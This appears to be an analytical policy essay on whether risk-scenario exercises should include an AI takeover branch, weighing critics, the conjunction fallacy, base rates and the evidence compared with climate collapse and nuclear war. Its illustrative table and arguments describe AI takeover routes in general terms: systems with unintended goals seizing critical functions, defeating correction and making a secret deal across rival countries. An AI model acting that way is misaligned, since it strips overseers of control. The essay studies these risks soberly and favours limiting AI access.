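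Recent attacks fit this approach. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. People were behind these attacks, which exploited well-known weaknesses. AI made an existing problem worse, and basic security would have prevented much of the harm.

None of this is a reason to leave takeover out. A study of connected risks can include takeover as one possible result, and would probably explain how it could happen better than a study of AI alone. But Cremer and Kemp's argument is a reason not to rank AI first only because nobody can rule out the worst case.

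Cremer and Kemp's most serious criticism is that studying extinction can be dangerous, because fear of it can justify almost any emergency power. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack and to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* illustrates the worry, since the president uses emergency powers to concentrate computing power in one company.

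### How takeover stories shape policy

Bareis and colleagues worry about the effect takeover stories have already had. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few months later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies liable for harm.

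Critics of including a takeover branch argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so discussing a hypothetical takeover leaves less time for monopolies, dependence on private infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. AI companies may even benefit from takeover warnings, because saying that a product could overpower humanity implies that it is powerful.

The review also finds that most of the papers describe AI as if it developed in isolation, rarely discussing who owns the data centres, where the chips come from or what governments might do. Many instead calculate a probability or a date. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". For example, one paper in the review estimates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned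 AI to about 0.05%. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the figure is 0.05% rather than 0.5%.

Much of this is persuasive, and it applies directly to the odds that the Lancet Commission borrowed from forecasters. The argument about politics is weaker. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so the bill shows the limits of the story's influence as much as its strength. The bill's safety tests and liability rules would also have been useful against present harms. The review also credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, which is odd because it describes him as an accelerationist.

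A story can influence politicians whether or not it is true. Bareis and colleagues call takeover a "wishful worry" rather than a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise, but they collected their papers in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Their best advice, to start from real material and political conditions, would improve a takeover branch. The British scenarios already reflect it in part by varying who has access to AI and how far countries cooperate.

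### Why a detailed story seems likely

A good scenario is specific, but the detail can mislead readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a suspension following an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

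The next table shows how this could happen with a takeover. The percentages are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are capable enough | 80% | 80% |
| Some have unintended goals | 50% | 40% |
| They get access to critical functions | 60% | 24% |
| Correction fails | 40% | 9.6% |
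| It starts at the leading AI company | 50% | 4.8% |
| A rival country's spies speed it up | 30% | 1.4% |
| The two countries' AI systems make a secret deal | 20% | 0.3% |

Each step sounds reasonable, but the full story is about 33 times less likely than the four premises alone. A reader who thinks takeover is more probable after reading the story has made the same mistake as the forecasters.

Defenders of the branch reply that many routes lead to the same outcome. The table puts the chance that a capable system with unintended goals exists at 40%. Such a system might gain lasting control through the armed forces, the financial system, the power grid, a government ministry or its developer's own data centres. If each route has a 5% chance of success, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Multiplying this by 40% gives a 9% chance of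 takeover, compared with 2% for any one route. Showing that one route would fail therefore does little to disprove takeover.

This reply also has limits, because all five routes depend on a capable system with the wrong goals. If the chance of such a system were 4% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 0.9%, however many routes anyone could think of. The routes probably aren't independent either, because a government that keeps AI out of its army is likely to be careful about using it in its ministries.

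Sceptics can also make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%. The steps in a takeover are also linked, because a system able to seize control would be better than today's systems at getting access and avoiding correction. The later probabilities should therefore be higher than they would be for an ordinary system.

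### What a lack of precedent shows

No AI system has ever taken over a country, and people sometimes treat this as evidence that none will. Nuclear war is a useful comparison. At least two hostile powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the annual chance of nuclear war had been 3%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 10% (0.97⁷⁷). At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by roughly nine to one.

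The record for takeover is much shorter. Assume, generously, that systems capable of attempting one have existed for a whole year. The chance of a year without a takeover is 97% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one, so we could learn almost nothing from that year about which rate is right. Earlier centuries are irrelevant because no system could have tried.

The lack of precedent for AI takeover isn't evidence of danger either, so the case for including a takeover branch has to rest on the four premises. The evidence for two of them is currently thin.

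### How the evidence compares with climate and war

| | Climate collapse | Nuclear war | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Long records of temperature and emissions | The bombings of 1945, many conventional wars, and recorded accidents and close calls | Laboratory results and incidents that people stopped |
| Models | Physical models that researchers can test against past climate | Physical models of fire, soot and harvests, but none that predicts a leader's decision | None that anyone has tested |
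| Base rate | Past famines and failed states, but under a milder climate | No nuclear war since 1945, so only a rough upper limit | None |
| Least certain step | From failed harvests to the collapse of many states | From a crisis to a launch | From a serious incident to permanent loss of control |

Of the three scenarios, climate change has by far the best evidence, but its advantage is greatest at the start of the causal chain from emissions to catastrophe. Scientists can estimate how much the planet will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, but they have no comparable model of what happens when several major harvests fail and fragile governments lose control. Similarly, researchers understand weapons much better than they understand the decisions people make in war. Scenarios in which climate change or war kills a quarter of humanity therefore rest partly on guesses about how people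 would behave.

The evidence on takeover is still weaker than the evidence on climate collapse and war. Famines, state failures and wars have happened many times, so historians can at least study how they begin and end. The incidents of 2026 provide the first real observations for takeover, but they concern only its early steps.

### Weighing threats with unequal evidence

RAND's researchers warned against treating low confidence as low probability, so poor evidence about takeover isn't in itself a reason to rank it lower. But the ranking may then depend mostly on whom a planner asks. If three advisers put the chance of a takeover this century at 0.01%, 1% and 10%, the average is about 3.7%, but it falls to about 0.5% without the highest estimate. Forecasters disagree at least this much.

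A single ranking by probability or expected deaths is therefore a poor way to compare takeover, climate collapse and war. Planners can use climate estimates to decide how high to build a sea wall, because better data will correct those estimates over time. Takeover estimates can't support that kind of calculation yet, but they can support the decision to include a takeover branch. Cremer and Kemp suggest a simple plausibility threshold to keep out fictional threats. Takeover seems to pass it after the events of 2026, because the evidence on two of the four premises now includes the behaviour of real systems.

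If an exercise includes takeover, the most useful question is which premise people could make false. The argument depends on all four, so halving the probability of any one halves the overall probability of takeover. The premise about access looks the most promising to target, since governments can decide how much control to give AI without first solving the technical problem of its goals. A power company that can still run its grid by hand would be harder for an AI system to control and would also cope better with a cyberattack or a war.
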